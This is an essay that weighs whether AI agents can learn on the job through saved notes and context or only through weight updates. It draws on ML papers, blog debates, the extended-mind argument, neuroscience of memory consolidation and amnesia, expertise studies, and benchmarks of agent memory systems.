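Xu and colleagues rely most on *ParamMem* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) for direct evidence that experience is better stored in weights. They describe it as a comparison in which agents that store their reflections in weights outperform agents that store them externally. The design is less clean than this description suggests. The model that solves the problems stays frozen. A second model, fine-tuned on reflections that another language model wrote about sample tasks, produces a list of likely mistakes, which the frozen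 model reads in its context. The lessons therefore do not come from the agent's own experience, and the frozen model still receives them as text.

The results are also mixed. With Llama-3.1-8B as the acting model, the agent with the trained helper solved 82.9% of problems on HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, against 79.6% for an agent that retrieved records of solved problems. On competition mathematics, retrieval did better, with 73.0% against 68.0% for the helper, and an agent that used both reached 75.5%. Xu and colleagues also say that the advantage of weights grows on held-out types of question, but Yao and colleagues don't test that in their main experiments.

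They cite a second comparison, on questions about events that happened after the models' training. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, built more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia's accounts of 2024, each meant to require combining several facts. (RAG, for retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual name for placing retrieved text in the context.) The results for one model, Llama2-7B, were typical:

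| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 27.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the raw text | 32.9% |
| Retrieved passages, weights frozen | 67.2% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 83.2% |

Random guessing would score 25%. Plain training on the text therefore achieved very little, and practice on questions made the weights competitive. One language model wrote the training questions and another wrote the test questions, but both worked from the same collection of passages, so the winning model had practised on closely related material in the format of the test. The frozen model had to choose an answer letter immediately, without first reasoning through the passages. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of fine-tuning can teach the answer format or shortcuts along with the knowledge. Xu and colleagues correctly report the large gain from retrieval in their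 discussion of evidence, but in their section on related work they say that fine-tuning improved reasoning over combined facts in this study "while RAG does not", which is inconsistent with the figures.

*Externalise the Memory* (2026) provides clearer evidence in the opposite direction. The researchers tested agents in a simulated physical environment. In their main comparison, which they preregistered, the agent that retrieved past experience succeeded 23 percentage points more often than one whose weights were trained on the same kind of experience. In an unplanned analysis that kept the weights identical, adding retrieval raised the success rate by 34 percentage points. These results are evidence against one method of training experience into weights, and a better method might do better. But the theorem's result for learning in weights can be achieved in practice only as far as existing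 training methods allow.

Xu and colleagues list the lack of a compute-matched test on frontier models as a limitation. In such a test, researchers would give two versions of a leading model, one that keeps notes and one that is trained, the same experience and total computation, then compare them on combinations neither had seen. Without it, researchers can use the theorem to decide what to measure, but not to predict the result.

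### A definition and a prediction

The paper makes one claim about what persists and another about performance. The first is that a frozen model's unassisted competence never changes, because its weights never change. This follows from the paper's definitions, so no experiment could refute it. In the opening pages, Xu and colleagues accept that such a model, given notes, may generalise to new cases by reasoning in its context. The conclusion is bolder and calls agentic memory "a lookup table, not a function". That is a prediction about how well these systems handle new cases, and it could be false.

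They predict that an agent relying on retrieval alone will not become more accurate on new combinations of concepts, however many sessions it has worked, and they want benchmark designers to test this. A frozen agent whose accuracy on such combinations kept rising with experience would refute them. The database agents' improvement is suggestive evidence against them, because the later questions differed from the earlier ones, but nobody checked how many of the later questions required the agent to combine lessons it had learned separately.

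The claim about persistence changes what an engineer has to check. *ENGRAM* (2026) builds a version of it into an agent that trains on its own experience. Before the new model goes into service, the system compares its performance without retrieved records to the old model's performance with them. It then decides for each skill whether the external records can be removed, and keeps them available for any skill that fails. By this standard, a model has learned a skill when it no longer needs the notes, which cannot be determined from scores measured with the notes available.

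But the definition leaves open whether the learner is the model alone or the model with its files. *Learning on the Job* (2026) takes the second view, treating an agent's saved documents as the part that is trained while the model stays frozen. It also cites a finding that a model given another model's notes can do worse than it would with none, because the notes record the first model's habits as well as knowledge of the task. Some of what the agent has gained therefore belongs to the particular pairing of model and notes, which makes the notes less like a reference book that any reader could use.

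*PEAM* (2026), which describes an agent that plays Minecraft, makes a version of the complaint that is easier to defend. It argues that retrieval works for recall, but that agents lack a way to turn selected experience into the model's own skills. Xu and colleagues similarly recommend keeping notes for recent, changing or deletable information and adding a separate process that trains durable lessons into the weights. They compare this division to the way the brain consolidates memories during sleep. They expect the process to need records of where each lesson came from and a way to roll back bad updates, since poisoned notes could otherwise corrupt the model itself.

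Fang and colleagues propose a similar division based on their own results. They suggest putting knowledge that recurs or that many users share into the weights, and keeping individual and current information in a text store. Even after the model has learned, they would check its answers against the store and treat the store as authoritative.

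## The case that context and notes are enough

Notes don't change the model, but they may still do everything its users need. Most people who hold this view give practical reasons. There is also a mathematical argument that text in the context already has the effect of a change to the weights, and a philosophical argument that a notebook can be part of its owner's memory. The three arguments are independent, and they don't all support the same conclusion.

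### A systems problem

Nathan Lambert answered Patel's essay on his blog, Interconnects, by rejecting the comparison with people. He compares AI to aviation, where engineers turned the Wright brothers' invention into a Boeing 737 and no longer try to build a bird. In his view, language models already reason, though not as humans do, and systems built from them will also learn continually in their own way. He calls Patel's complaint "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He says the model lacks information a colleague would have, because nobody has gathered it in a form the model can read.

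Lambert uses his own blog as an example. By GPT-5 Pro's estimate, everything published there comes to about 500,000 tokens, which would fit into an existing context window. He bet that if someone tagged each post with its topic and how well it did, a model could easily make useful suggestions about his writing, though he had not tried it. Writing in 2025, he expected better tools for managing a user's context in 2026, and expected that in 2027 models would use that context well enough to seem to adapt quickly.

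He agrees with Patel that present language models are "hopeless" at continual learning without such memory features. He also concedes that this route may not lead to superintelligence, and that models will still need training for the hardest work, such as original biological research. But he argues that many jobs that require learning on the job don't require that kind of intelligence.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies to Patel's evidence more directly in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He proposes saving a set of rewrites like Patel's and starting each new session with them, to reproduce what the model picked up from Patel's rewritten paragraphs. This should work because the weights never changed during the original session. Whatever the model picked up came from the text in its context, so the same text should produce the same behaviour again. Claude Code also undid an improvement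 because a summary had left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz would put that reason in a code comment, though he doesn't know whether that works yet.

Mowshowitz also doubts the saxophone comparison. A teacher who writes notes for a model can test them on the same model in the same state as often as necessary, and can give it millions of tokens to consult. The model can also build tools. Mowshowitz is confident that, with enough work, he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. He would add adapters trained on a user's preferences, and occasionally fine-tune the whole model, to cover what notes can't convey. He therefore relies on some weight updates, but not on a model that learns from every conversation.

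However, six months of an editor's work would not fit in the context window. Something has to select what to keep, and that selection is where Patel's summary failed.

### Fifty days of notes

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *When Memories Get Good*, works out how far a selection of notes might stretch. After each task, the model writes a few short memories that stay in its context permanently, along with detailed documentation that it can look up on disk. Suppose the window holds a million tokens and half of it has to stay free for the task in hand. At ten tasks a day and 1,000 tokens of new memories per task, the other half fills up in

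500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

At 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space for notes in the context window would last 500 days. By then the developer will probably have released a better model, which can compress the notes and continue from them. These numbers are invented, but they show that the window need not fill up quickly if most memories only point to where the details are stored.

Handing notes from one model to its successor may be harder than this suggests, because one model's notes can hinder another. The successor might have to rewrite the notes before it could use them. Writing good notes is also difficult, because the model has to predict what information a fresh copy of itself will lack. The essay's author thinks current models do this poorly, and has seen Kimi K2.5 bring up a saved note when it was irrelevant.

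The author suggests training models to write and use notes. A model would finish a task and write notes, and a new copy would then receive them and attempt more tasks, most of them similar to the first but some unrelated. The reward would depend on both copies' scores, minus a penalty for long notes. The unrelated tasks are meant to teach the model when to ignore its notes. The author had not run the experiment.

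The essay distinguishes having the right information from being able to do more with it, and concedes that under this scheme ability improves only when a new model arrives. So it answers Patel only if what his editors learn in six months is mostly information. If they mostly gain skill, better notes will help less, and after fifty days of notes the model could still edit about as well as it did at the start.

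### What Amodei claimed

Amodei's remark that continual learning may be easier than it looks comes from Big Technology Podcast's *AI's Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (2025), an interview released on 30 July, though Transformer dated the remark to August 2025. He mainly argued that a great deal would happen even if nobody ever solved continual learning. He imagined ten million Nobel prize winners who could not read new textbooks or absorb any new information, and said they would still make many breakthroughs in biology.

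He added that models do learn within the context window, and that nothing in principle prevents a context of 100 million words, roughly what he estimated a person hears in a lifetime. That would be over a hundred times longer than the million-token windows now common. He claimed only that it would fill "many of the gaps. Not all the gaps", and mentioned updating the weights as another possibility.

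Amodei was more specific on the Dwarkesh Podcast on 13 February 2026. He described in-context learning as similar to what people do on the job, but "a little weaker and a little short term". He said that this, together with the broad knowledge and skills that models get from training, "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, though he added that he didn't know for sure. He also said that Anthropic was working on letting a single model learn on the job, and that there was a good chance of solving this within a year or two. He therefore supports the case for context less strongly than people sometimes suggest, since he thinks context might be enough but is still looking for something better.

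Amodei's best example is programming. A new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model reads the code into its context and starts work. Amodei said people rarely complain that Claude Code hasn't worked at the company for a year. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code serves as an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei took this as a concession, because if reading the code is enough, everything the engineer had to learn on the job could come from the context.

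Patel and Amodei can both be right. Reading can replace months of experience where the written record is complete, but that doesn't tell us how many jobs have such a record. Even code can be an incomplete record. Patel's files contained the improvement that Claude Code undid, but not the reason for it. For video editing, Amodei expects the model to assemble its own record by watching earlier interviews, studying past edits, reading what viewers said online and questioning the staff. That is a plausible way to learn what an audience likes, but he described no trial of it. A lack of complaints is also weak evidence about performance. Patel cited a study from the previous year in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI tools but got about 20% less done. Amodei answered that the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable.

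They also disagreed about context length. Patel said people find that models get worse at considering everything in a very long context. Amodei sees this as an engineering problem. A company has to train the model on long contexts, not just offer them to customers, and its chips need enough memory for the intermediate results that the model stores for every token.

### Context as a temporary change of weights

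The mathematical argument starts with how a transformer, the design behind most language models, processes context. It represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector. A step called attention mixes information from the rest of the context into this vector, and the next layer multiplies the result by a grid of weights, W.

Suppose that the vector would be a without a certain note in the context, and that the note changes it to a + Δa. The layer's output is then

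W(a + Δa) = Wa + WΔa

Could different weights give the same output without the note? They could if we add to W a grid M for which Ma = WΔa. One that always works, provided a is not zero, is

M = WΔa aᵀ / (aᵀa)

Here aᵀ is the vector a written as a row, and aᵀa is the sum of the squares of its entries. Multiplying M by a cancels the factor aᵀa and leaves WΔa.

For example, let W have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), let a be (1, 1), and let the note add (2, 0) to a. With the note, the layer receives (3, 1) and returns (6, 4). Adding M to W gives the same output without the note. Here WΔa is (4, 2) and aᵀa is 2, so M has the rows (2, 2) and (1, 1). The new weights have the rows (4, 2) and (2, 2), which turn the original (1, 1) into (6, 4).

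The idea that a model in some sense retrains itself as it reads is older than this formula. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) traces it to work such as a 2023 study by Akyürek and colleagues, which showed that transformers can imitate standard learning algorithms, including gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used in ordinary training. Dai and colleagues argued that year that in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning, but their proof covered only a simplified form of attention. Dherin and colleagues, at Google Research, derived the formula for any kind of layer that brings in context. They also proved that M has the smallest sum of squared entries of any change that reproduces the context's effect.

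Complete transformers also need a correction to the constants that the layer adds to its output. With this correction, the two routes agreed to about one part in a million when Dherin and colleagues compared them in a ten-layer transformer. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the result to every position in the text and to a more realistic arrangement of layers. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proved a version for a block modelled on Gemma, Google's family of open models.

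For a single calculation, a model that only reads notes can be identical to a retrained model. This undermines one simple objection to notes, that a model which only reads must work in a fundamentally different way.

However, an "implicit weight update" is not evidence that the model has learned anything useful. Dherin and colleagues point out that their result holds for any text and any weights, so even an untrained network with random weights undergoes such an update when given gibberish. They also acknowledge that any series of additions to the weights can be described as gradient descent on some measure of error. Their evidence for real learning is an experiment on fitting linear functions, in which adding examples to the context reduced a model's errors much as fine-tuning on them did, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions.

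The result is also limited to one direction. It turns every context into a weight change, but showing that context is *enough* would require turning every useful weight change into a context. In a single layer this can be impossible. If both rows of the weight matrix W are (1, 0), the two output numbers are always equal, whatever the context does to the input, while a change to W could easily make them differ. A full model has many layers, which may overcome this limit. Experiments are needed to determine whether frozen models can learn really new concepts by reading.

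### One input at a time

Defenders of weight updates have a further reply, which is that M belongs to one input. In the example, suppose the note also adds (2, 0) to another vector, (1, −1):

| Vector without the note | Output without the note | Output with the note | Output with M added to W, no note |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (6, 4) | (6, 4) |
| (1, −1) | (2, 0) | (6, 2) | (2, 0) |

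The note affects both outputs, but the M calculated for the first vector has no effect on the second. In a real model, the note would also shift different vectors by different amounts. Innocenti and Achour find that each position in the text needs its own update. Dherin and colleagues conclude that, for transformers in general, no single fixed change to the weights can exactly reproduce the effect of a context.

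M also lasts only as long as the context, because the computer never calculates or stores it. Once the note about prices in cents is gone, the change it was equivalent to is gone too, and a harness can restore the effect only by supplying the note again. Xu and colleagues object to this dependence.

An approximate patch can be permanent. Dherin and colleagues looked for the single change to W that best reproduced the context's effect on up to 100 sample inputs. As they used more samples, the patched model's outputs without the context came closer to the original model's outputs with it, even on 100 inputs it had not seen. They tested this only on a one-layer transformer fitting linear functions. If it worked in a large model, it could move lessons from the context into the weights, but it would carry the usual risk to older abilities, and someone who thought notes were enough would have little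 reason to want it.

### Otto's notebook

The philosophical argument is about what counts as part of the learner. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) describe two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes new information in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that we should say the same of Otto before he opens the notebook, because the entry guides his actions in the same way that Inga's memory guides hers. They conclude that the notebook is part of his mind.

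They don't think that everything a person might look up qualifies. Otto's case is clear because it has these features:

1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and wrote it down for that reason.

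They have doubts about the last of these, since a person might acquire a belief through subliminal perception or tampering with memory.

An agent's notes can meet the first two conditions, depending on the harness. A rule that appears in the context at the start of every session is at least as available as Otto's notebook. A note in a large archive is a weaker case, because the agent may not search for it or the search may miss it. Clark and Chalmers similarly say that if a person often answers "I don't know" without checking a personal organiser, its contents count less clearly as that person's beliefs.

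Automatic acceptance is a harder condition to meet, because a well-engineered agent often needs to question its notes. In the database task, the agent should stop trusting its rule about the old price column once the prices have moved. Inga might also doubt her memory if she found a car park on 53rd Street, so an occasional check shouldn't disqualify a note. But an agent that verified every note before using it would be treating its notes more like an outside source than its own memory. Nobody knows whether a language model does anything consciously, so we can't tell whether it meets the condition of conscious acceptance. A weaker condition would require only that the agent wrote the note because it had found the content to be correct. This would admit the rule about cents and exclude a note planted by an attacker.

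If notes count as part of the learner, taking them away doesn't show what Xu and colleagues think it shows. Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that a mind consists only of what one can bring to any task, whatever the surroundings, which is close to the idea of unassisted competence. They reply that what matters is whether the outside part is reliably available. Removing it lowers performance, just as removing part of the brain would. On this view, the database agents do worse without their notes because removing the notes damages the learner.

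Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reject the whole argument. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, they accuse its supporters of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", inferring that something is part of a thinking agent from its causal connection to one. They also require that mental states have content of their own, a condition they first proposed in *The bounds of cognition* (2001). The ink in Otto's notebook means 53rd Street only because people use those marks that way, while Inga's memory, they would say, doesn't get its meaning from convention.

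The charge of fallacy may not be fair, because Clark and Chalmers rely on the notebook doing the same job as a memory, not just on its connection to Otto. In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher deny that the main argument commits the fallacy. They would still set a stricter condition, that the system as a whole take responsibility for what its parts mean. An agent that notices it went wrong by following a note, and then rewrites the note, seems closer to meeting that condition than one that pastes in whatever a search returns.

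The requirement that any part of a mind have content of its own would exclude an agent's notes, which are ordinary text. But it favors weight updates only if a model's weights have such content, which is just as controversial. If the weights get their meaning only from human language and human users, then neither a note nor an adapter is part of a mind, and the requirement gives no reason to store a lesson in one rather than the other.

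If Clark and Chalmers are right, a notebook can be memory, but it doesn't follow that filling one is learning, in the sense of getting better at something. Otto could copy a thousand addresses into his notebook and be no better at finding his way around an unfamiliar city. But if he noticed that many museums he had visited were closed on Mondays, wrote that down, and then began checking the opening hours of museums he hadn't visited before setting out, he would have learned something about museums.

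## How far the comparison with human learning holds

If Otto can learn about museums by writing down what he notices and acting on it, agents that combine notes with feedback seem to do much the same. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes several such designs besides Reflexion. ExpeL draws general lessons from practice tasks and gives the agent those instead of the full records, and ReasoningBank distils strategies from both successes and failures. If people learn from experience in the same way, it would be odd to deny that these agents are learning. Unlike frozen models, however, people also learn in a way that leaves them with no record to look up.

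### A fast store and a slow one

An influential theory of how the brain divides this work comes from McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. They propose that the hippocampus, a structure deep inside the brain, works with its neighbouring areas to store single experiences quickly. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns slowly and picks up what many experiences have in common. Material passes from one to the other like this:

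1. An experience produces a pattern of activity across the neocortex, and a compressed version of the pattern reaches the hippocampus.
2. Connections in the hippocampus change enough to store the pattern after one or a few exposures.
3. Later, the hippocampus reactivates the pattern in the neocortex. This can happen because something in the world resembles part of it, or during rest and sleep, when researchers call it replay.
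4. Each reactivation changes the connections in the neocortex slightly. After enough of them, the memory no longer depends on the hippocampus.

The neocortex has to learn slowly because any one experience may be unusual. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (2016), give the example of a child who has met many friendly dogs and then meets an aggressive one. A simple formula shows the problem. Let m be the child's estimate of how often dogs are dangerous, and let x be 1 for a dangerous dog and 0 for a friendly one. After each dog, the estimate becomes

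m + α(x − m)

where α is the learning rate. If m is close to 0 and α is 0.5, one bad dog raises the estimate to about a half. If α is 0.01, it rises to about 1%, which is more reasonable after a hundred friendly dogs. Large changes also risk catastrophic forgetting, because the same connections hold knowledge of other animals. Replay reduces this risk by mixing new experiences with old ones.

The brain also needs the fast store because learning slowly would be disastrous in some situations, such as after meeting a lion at a watering hole. Replay can also favour surprising or rewarding events, so one important experience can influence learning more than its frequency alone would allow.

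Experiments on animals support the idea that memories move out of the hippocampus. In two studies, rats whose hippocampus was damaged within a day of an experience performed at chance, but rats damaged later did much better. Kumaran and colleagues also report that direct recordings in rats show replay at about twenty times the original speed, and that experiments disrupting the brain activity that carries replay impaired consolidation.

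### The half that agents have

Xu and colleagues argue that most agents have the hippocampal half of this system. A harness can save a note after one event, keep it separate from other notes, and find it again from a partial match. The frozen model's weights are a rough counterpart to the neocortex, since they hold general knowledge built up gradually in training from a vast number of examples. But the weights no longer change, so nothing passes into them from the notes.

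Some designers want to reproduce the slow half within the notes. Pattichis and Dovrolis (2026), in *Continual Knowledge Updating in LLM Systems*, say that a memory which only grows is accumulating, while one that consolidates, forgets and reorganises itself is learning. In their design, each link between two concepts has a fast strength f and a slow strength s, which change at the rates

df/dt = −f/τ_f + C(s − f) + I

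ds/dt = −s/τ_s + C(f − s)

Here I is positive when a new document mentions both concepts and zero otherwise, C sets how strongly f and s pull on each other, and τ_s is much larger than τ_f, so s fades more slowly. A single mention raises f briefly. Repeated mentions gradually raise s, which then keeps f from fading. Pattichis and Dovrolis have checked this behaviour only on a stream of Wikipedia documents and have not tested whether it improves answers. Even if it does, it will change only which passages the model receives, not how well the model uses them.

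But resembling the hippocampus may limit an agent less than Xu and colleagues suggest. Kumaran and colleagues accept evidence that the hippocampus supports some generalisation. Someone who has seen A with B, and separately B with C, can activate both memories together and work out that A and C are related. An agent can make the same inference by retrieving two notes. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* (2026) adds that people often learn within minutes how events are related, and that the hippocampus seems to be involved.

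### Skill without memories of practice

The strongest evidence against treating all human learning as retrieval comes from people with amnesia. In the 1950s, surgeons treated the epilepsy of a man called H.M. by removing much of the hippocampus and nearby tissue from both sides of his brain. He kept his intelligence and his older memories but could no longer form lasting memories of events. In *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, Stanley and Krakauer (2013) describe how the psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he did not remember having tried it before.

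Patients other than H.M. have shown the same pattern, and with skills other than tracing. McClelland and colleagues report that people with similar damage learned to read mirror-reversed print. After studying strings of symbols that followed hidden rules, they were also as accurate as people with normal memory at judging whether new strings followed those rules. But they were very poor at learning arbitrary pairs of words or new facts. *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia* describes a study of ten patients with amnesia who could still learn skills useful in everyday life. *New Learning of Music after Bilateral Medial Temporal Lobe Damage* (Valtonen, Gregory and colleagues, 2014) reports that an amateur viola player with almost no hippocampus left could still learn new pieces.

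Some of what people gain from practice therefore doesn't depend on recalling the practice. A frozen model gains nothing of this kind. H.M. improved with practice despite his amnesia, so the common comparison between a language model without notes and a patient with amnesia understates the model's limitation.

Stanley and Krakauer argue that skill requires retained knowledge. Milner gave H.M. fresh instructions each day. Shumita Roy and Norman Park later found that patients with amnesia got better at handling unfamiliar tools, but only because someone explained the tools to them again each day. Stanley and Krakauer argue that such patients make their movements more precise without acquiring the whole skill, since a tennis player who needed daily reminders of what a racket is for would hardly count as skilled. If they are right, human skill needs something like an AI system's notes as well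 as something like its weight updates.

It is also unclear how H.M. managed the mirror tracing. *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* (2021) cites evidence that people's unconscious adjustments to their movements hinder them in mirror tasks, even after a few days of practice.

This evidence supports Patel's saxophone example more than the office-work one. Playing the saxophone takes precise movements, which H.M. could improve. The rule that electronics prices are in cents is an arbitrary new fact, which he would have forgotten. Video editing probably involves both kinds of learning, but we can't determine the proportion from the studies of amnesia.

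### What experts see in a problem

Xu and colleagues also rely on a study of expertise in physics. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 textbook problems to eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a course in mechanics. Both groups sorted the problems by how they would solve them, without working out the answers. The undergraduates grouped problems that involved similar objects, such as blocks on inclined planes. The doctoral students grouped problems that could be solved with the same law, such as the conservation of energy, even when the objects had nothing in common. Both groups made about the same number of piles, but the doctoral students took 45 seconds per problem and the undergraduates took 30.

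In a second test, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 problems in which the objects and the relevant laws varied separately. One novice put two problems under "Conservation of Energy" because their wording mentioned energy, though solving them required conservation of momentum. A retrieval system that compares wording could easily make the same mistake.

Xu and colleagues take the study by Chi and colleagues to show that expertise changes how people represent knowledge, not what they have stored. But the study didn't follow anyone from novice to expert, and its experts also knew more than its novices. When asked to talk about inclined planes for three minutes, an expert described the same physical features as a novice, but also the laws that might apply and the conditions for using each. The researchers could rewrite her remarks as if-then rules, which an AI agent could save.

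How to recognise when a rule applies may be harder to write down than the rule itself. When Chi and colleagues asked people to circle the words that helped them judge a problem's difficulty, experts and novices chose many of the same words. But in another task, experts said they had relied on features that the text did not state, such as a clear "before and after" or the absence of outside forces. A capable frozen model can infer such features in physics problems because its training covered physics. The comparison with novices is more relevant in a field that its training did not cover, where it may retrieve the right rule but fail to recognise that it applies.

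The divide between novices and experts may also be less sharp than the original study suggests. In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, Mason and Singh tested three introductory classes of more than a hundred students each and found considerable overlap between the better beginners and graduate students.

### People look things up too

Xu and colleagues write that a chess grandmaster who meets a new position reasons from principles instead of recalling a similar one. But Chi and colleagues cite research that chess experts remember positions better than other players because they have stored many familiar patterns, and think it plausible that these patterns directly suggest moves. Expertise in chess could therefore rest partly on storing a very large number of cases and recognising them quickly.

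People also depend on written records. A lawyer looks up precedents and a pilot works through a checklist, but both have still learned from experience, including where to look and how to apply what they find. If a frozen agent doesn't get better at reading its notes, that is a larger difference from the lawyer than its reliance on notes.

Human memory is not a more faithful record either. Liang and colleagues explain that recalling an event can open the memory to change, and the brain may then strengthen, weaken or update it. Reading a text file does not change it, but if a system rewrites its notes after using them, they become more like human memories in this respect. Rewriting can correct mistakes, but it can also introduce new ones.

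### What one correction teaches

Suppose an experienced editor tells a new colleague, "This clip starts too late, because viewers need to hear the question first." That one sentence contains the fault, the reason for it and a hint about the audience, so the colleague can fix the clip, look for the same fault in others, and start thinking about what else viewers might not know.

A score supplies much less information. A mark on a ten-point scale carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and a pass or fail carries at most one bit. A score also doesn't show which of the model's decisions lowered it, so reinforcement learning has to infer this by comparing many attempts.

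A saved critique is closer to what the colleague heard, because it can give the reason in words. But a model that writes its own critique first has to find the reason, and the database agent that wrote the note about average prices never did. A critique that blames the wrong cause could be worse than no critique if the model follows it in every later session.

A correction can also affect a person in ways that a saved critique cannot affect a frozen model. Kumaran and colleagues report that the neocortex can take in new information quickly when it fits what a person already knows. Replay can then go over the same event many times in a single period of sleep. Rereading a critique has no such effect on a frozen model. (Google researchers have proposed a "sleep" phase that does update a language model's weights.)

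People don't always learn from a single correction. Learning to trace a shape seen only in a mirror takes many attempts, but each attempt shows where the line went wrong, which is far more informative than a score at the end. When a person learns faster than a model, some of the difference may come from better feedback rather than a better way of learning.

### Memory systems in psychologists' experiments

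Ding and Wu (2026), in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, adapted four kinds of experiment from research on memory to test agents' notes:

- **Interference.** People learn to pair A with B and later A with C, and the two pairings compete.
- **Misinformation.** Elizabeth Loftus and others showed that misleading details supplied after an event can distort people's memory of it.
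- **Strength.** People find it harder to overwrite something they have learned repeatedly.
- **Reactivation.** Karim Nader and colleagues found that recalling an established memory can make it temporarily easier to alter.

The test has 56 episodes, 14 of each kind, averaging about 22 conversations each. An early conversation might establish which gym a user goes to. After some unrelated talk, a different gym comes up, either because the user has switched or because of unreliable information, such as a rumour. The questions then cover the current and previous gym, who mentioned the new one, and whether anything changed and why.

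Ding and Wu ran six memory systems on the episodes, starting each episode with an empty store. The same model, Gemini 3 Flash, answered all 224 questions from whatever each system had retained and retrieved. For comparison, it also answered them with the full conversations in its context. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Memory system | All questions | When it should accept a change | When it should keep the old fact | Source and status of claims |
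|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 41.5 | 28.6 | 54.5 | 17.7 |
| MemoryOS | 60.3 | 54.5 | 66.1 | 33.9 |
| Graphiti | 62.5 | 58.9 | 66.1 | 41.9 |
| LangMem | 65.2 | 63.4 | 67.0 | 46.8 |
| Cognee | 81.7 | 75.0 | 88.4 | 64.5 |
| A-MEM | 88.4 | 91.1 | 85.7 | 64.5 |
| Full conversations | 88.8 | – | – | 66.1 |

The best system did nearly as well as using the full conversations, while the worst rejected or missed most valid changes. Systems with similar total scores could also differ in which facts they got right. Graphiti gave the previous fact correctly 96.4% of the time and the current one 66.1%, whereas LangMem scored 67.9% on previous facts and 80.4% on current ones.

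Losing track of sources was a common failure. Ding and Wu checked these errors by hand and found that Mem0 had failed to keep the necessary information in 20 of 27 cases. The same failure explained only 2 of A-MEM's 8 errors. People also forget sources. McClelland and colleagues suggest that someone who recalls Neil Armstrong's words on the Moon in many settings may remember the words but forget the occasion when they first heard them. But this happens gradually, as a fact becomes general knowledge. A memory system can lose the source as soon as it writes the note, before anyone knows whether the claim is reliable.

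Simple retrieval's score also fell, from 79.0% to 29.2%, when the evidence for a change was spread over two conversations. When Ding and Wu gave the model the relevant conversations directly, it scored 89.6% on these cases, so it could combine the evidence but the search had not found all of it.

Ding and Wu compared the systems' answers with correct answers rather than with those of human participants, so these scores don't measure how closely the systems resemble people. Someone whose memory changed after a misleading remark would lose marks, so a perfect score on misinformation would mean that a system lacked a well-known human weakness. The four kinds of experiment may not measure four separate abilities, since the six systems' scores on them were closely correlated (0.93 on average).

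### Point by point

The table compares a person with an agent that has feedback, notes and frozen weights.

| Part of learning | Person | Agent | Does the likeness hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a single event | The hippocampus stores it quickly | The harness saves a note | Yes |
| Recalling it from a partial cue | Part of a scene can bring back the rest | A search can find a note from a partial match | Mostly, though the search may miss an event that differs in wording |
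| Combining separate events | Can connect memories that share an element | Can connect notes if it retrieves all of them | Yes, when the search succeeds |
| Forming general knowledge | Replay gradually changes the neocortex | A model can write a rule, but must read it again to use it | Partly |
| Improving without recalling the practice | Patients with amnesia can do this | Returns to its starting level without notes | No |
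| Recognising which principle applies | Improves with training and experience | Depends on earlier training and on what the notes contain | Uncertain in unfamiliar fields |
| Using an explained correction | Can apply the reason elsewhere, and may absorb it | Can apply the reason elsewhere while the note is in its context | Partly |
| Using a bare score | Has to work out what went wrong | Has to work out what went wrong, then write it down | Yes, but neither learns much from one score |
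| Preserving a memory | Recall can alter it | Reading leaves a note unchanged, but rewriting can alter it | No, often to the agent's advantage |

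## Whether a frozen model can take in new concepts from its context

Recognising which principle applies is even harder when the principle uses terms that are new to the model. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2026 that a frozen model can't overcome this difficulty by reading, however long its context. He sums up the claim as "You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn". He thinks a model trained to copy what a learner does will not pick up the learner's ability to keep learning.

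Byrnes distinguishes keeping track of information from building knowledge. An example of information is the fact that electronics prices are in cents. He uses "knowledge" to mean new ways of thinking about a subject that build on earlier ones, like those a 15-year-old develops while becoming an expert by 35. He says that no set of notes could replace those twenty years.

### Copying a learner

Byrnes's first example is a program that learns the Atari game Breakout. It starts with random weights, changes them as it plays, and becomes good over a million steps. Suppose developers train a transformer on the whole record until it can predict the program's next move, then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play on. Byrnes expects it to play roughly as well as the program it imitates, but not to keep improving over the next ten million moves, as the program itself might. To keep improving,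 the frozen transformer would have to reproduce, in temporary calculations, everything the program does by changing its weights. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out the result of millions of such changes is to make them.

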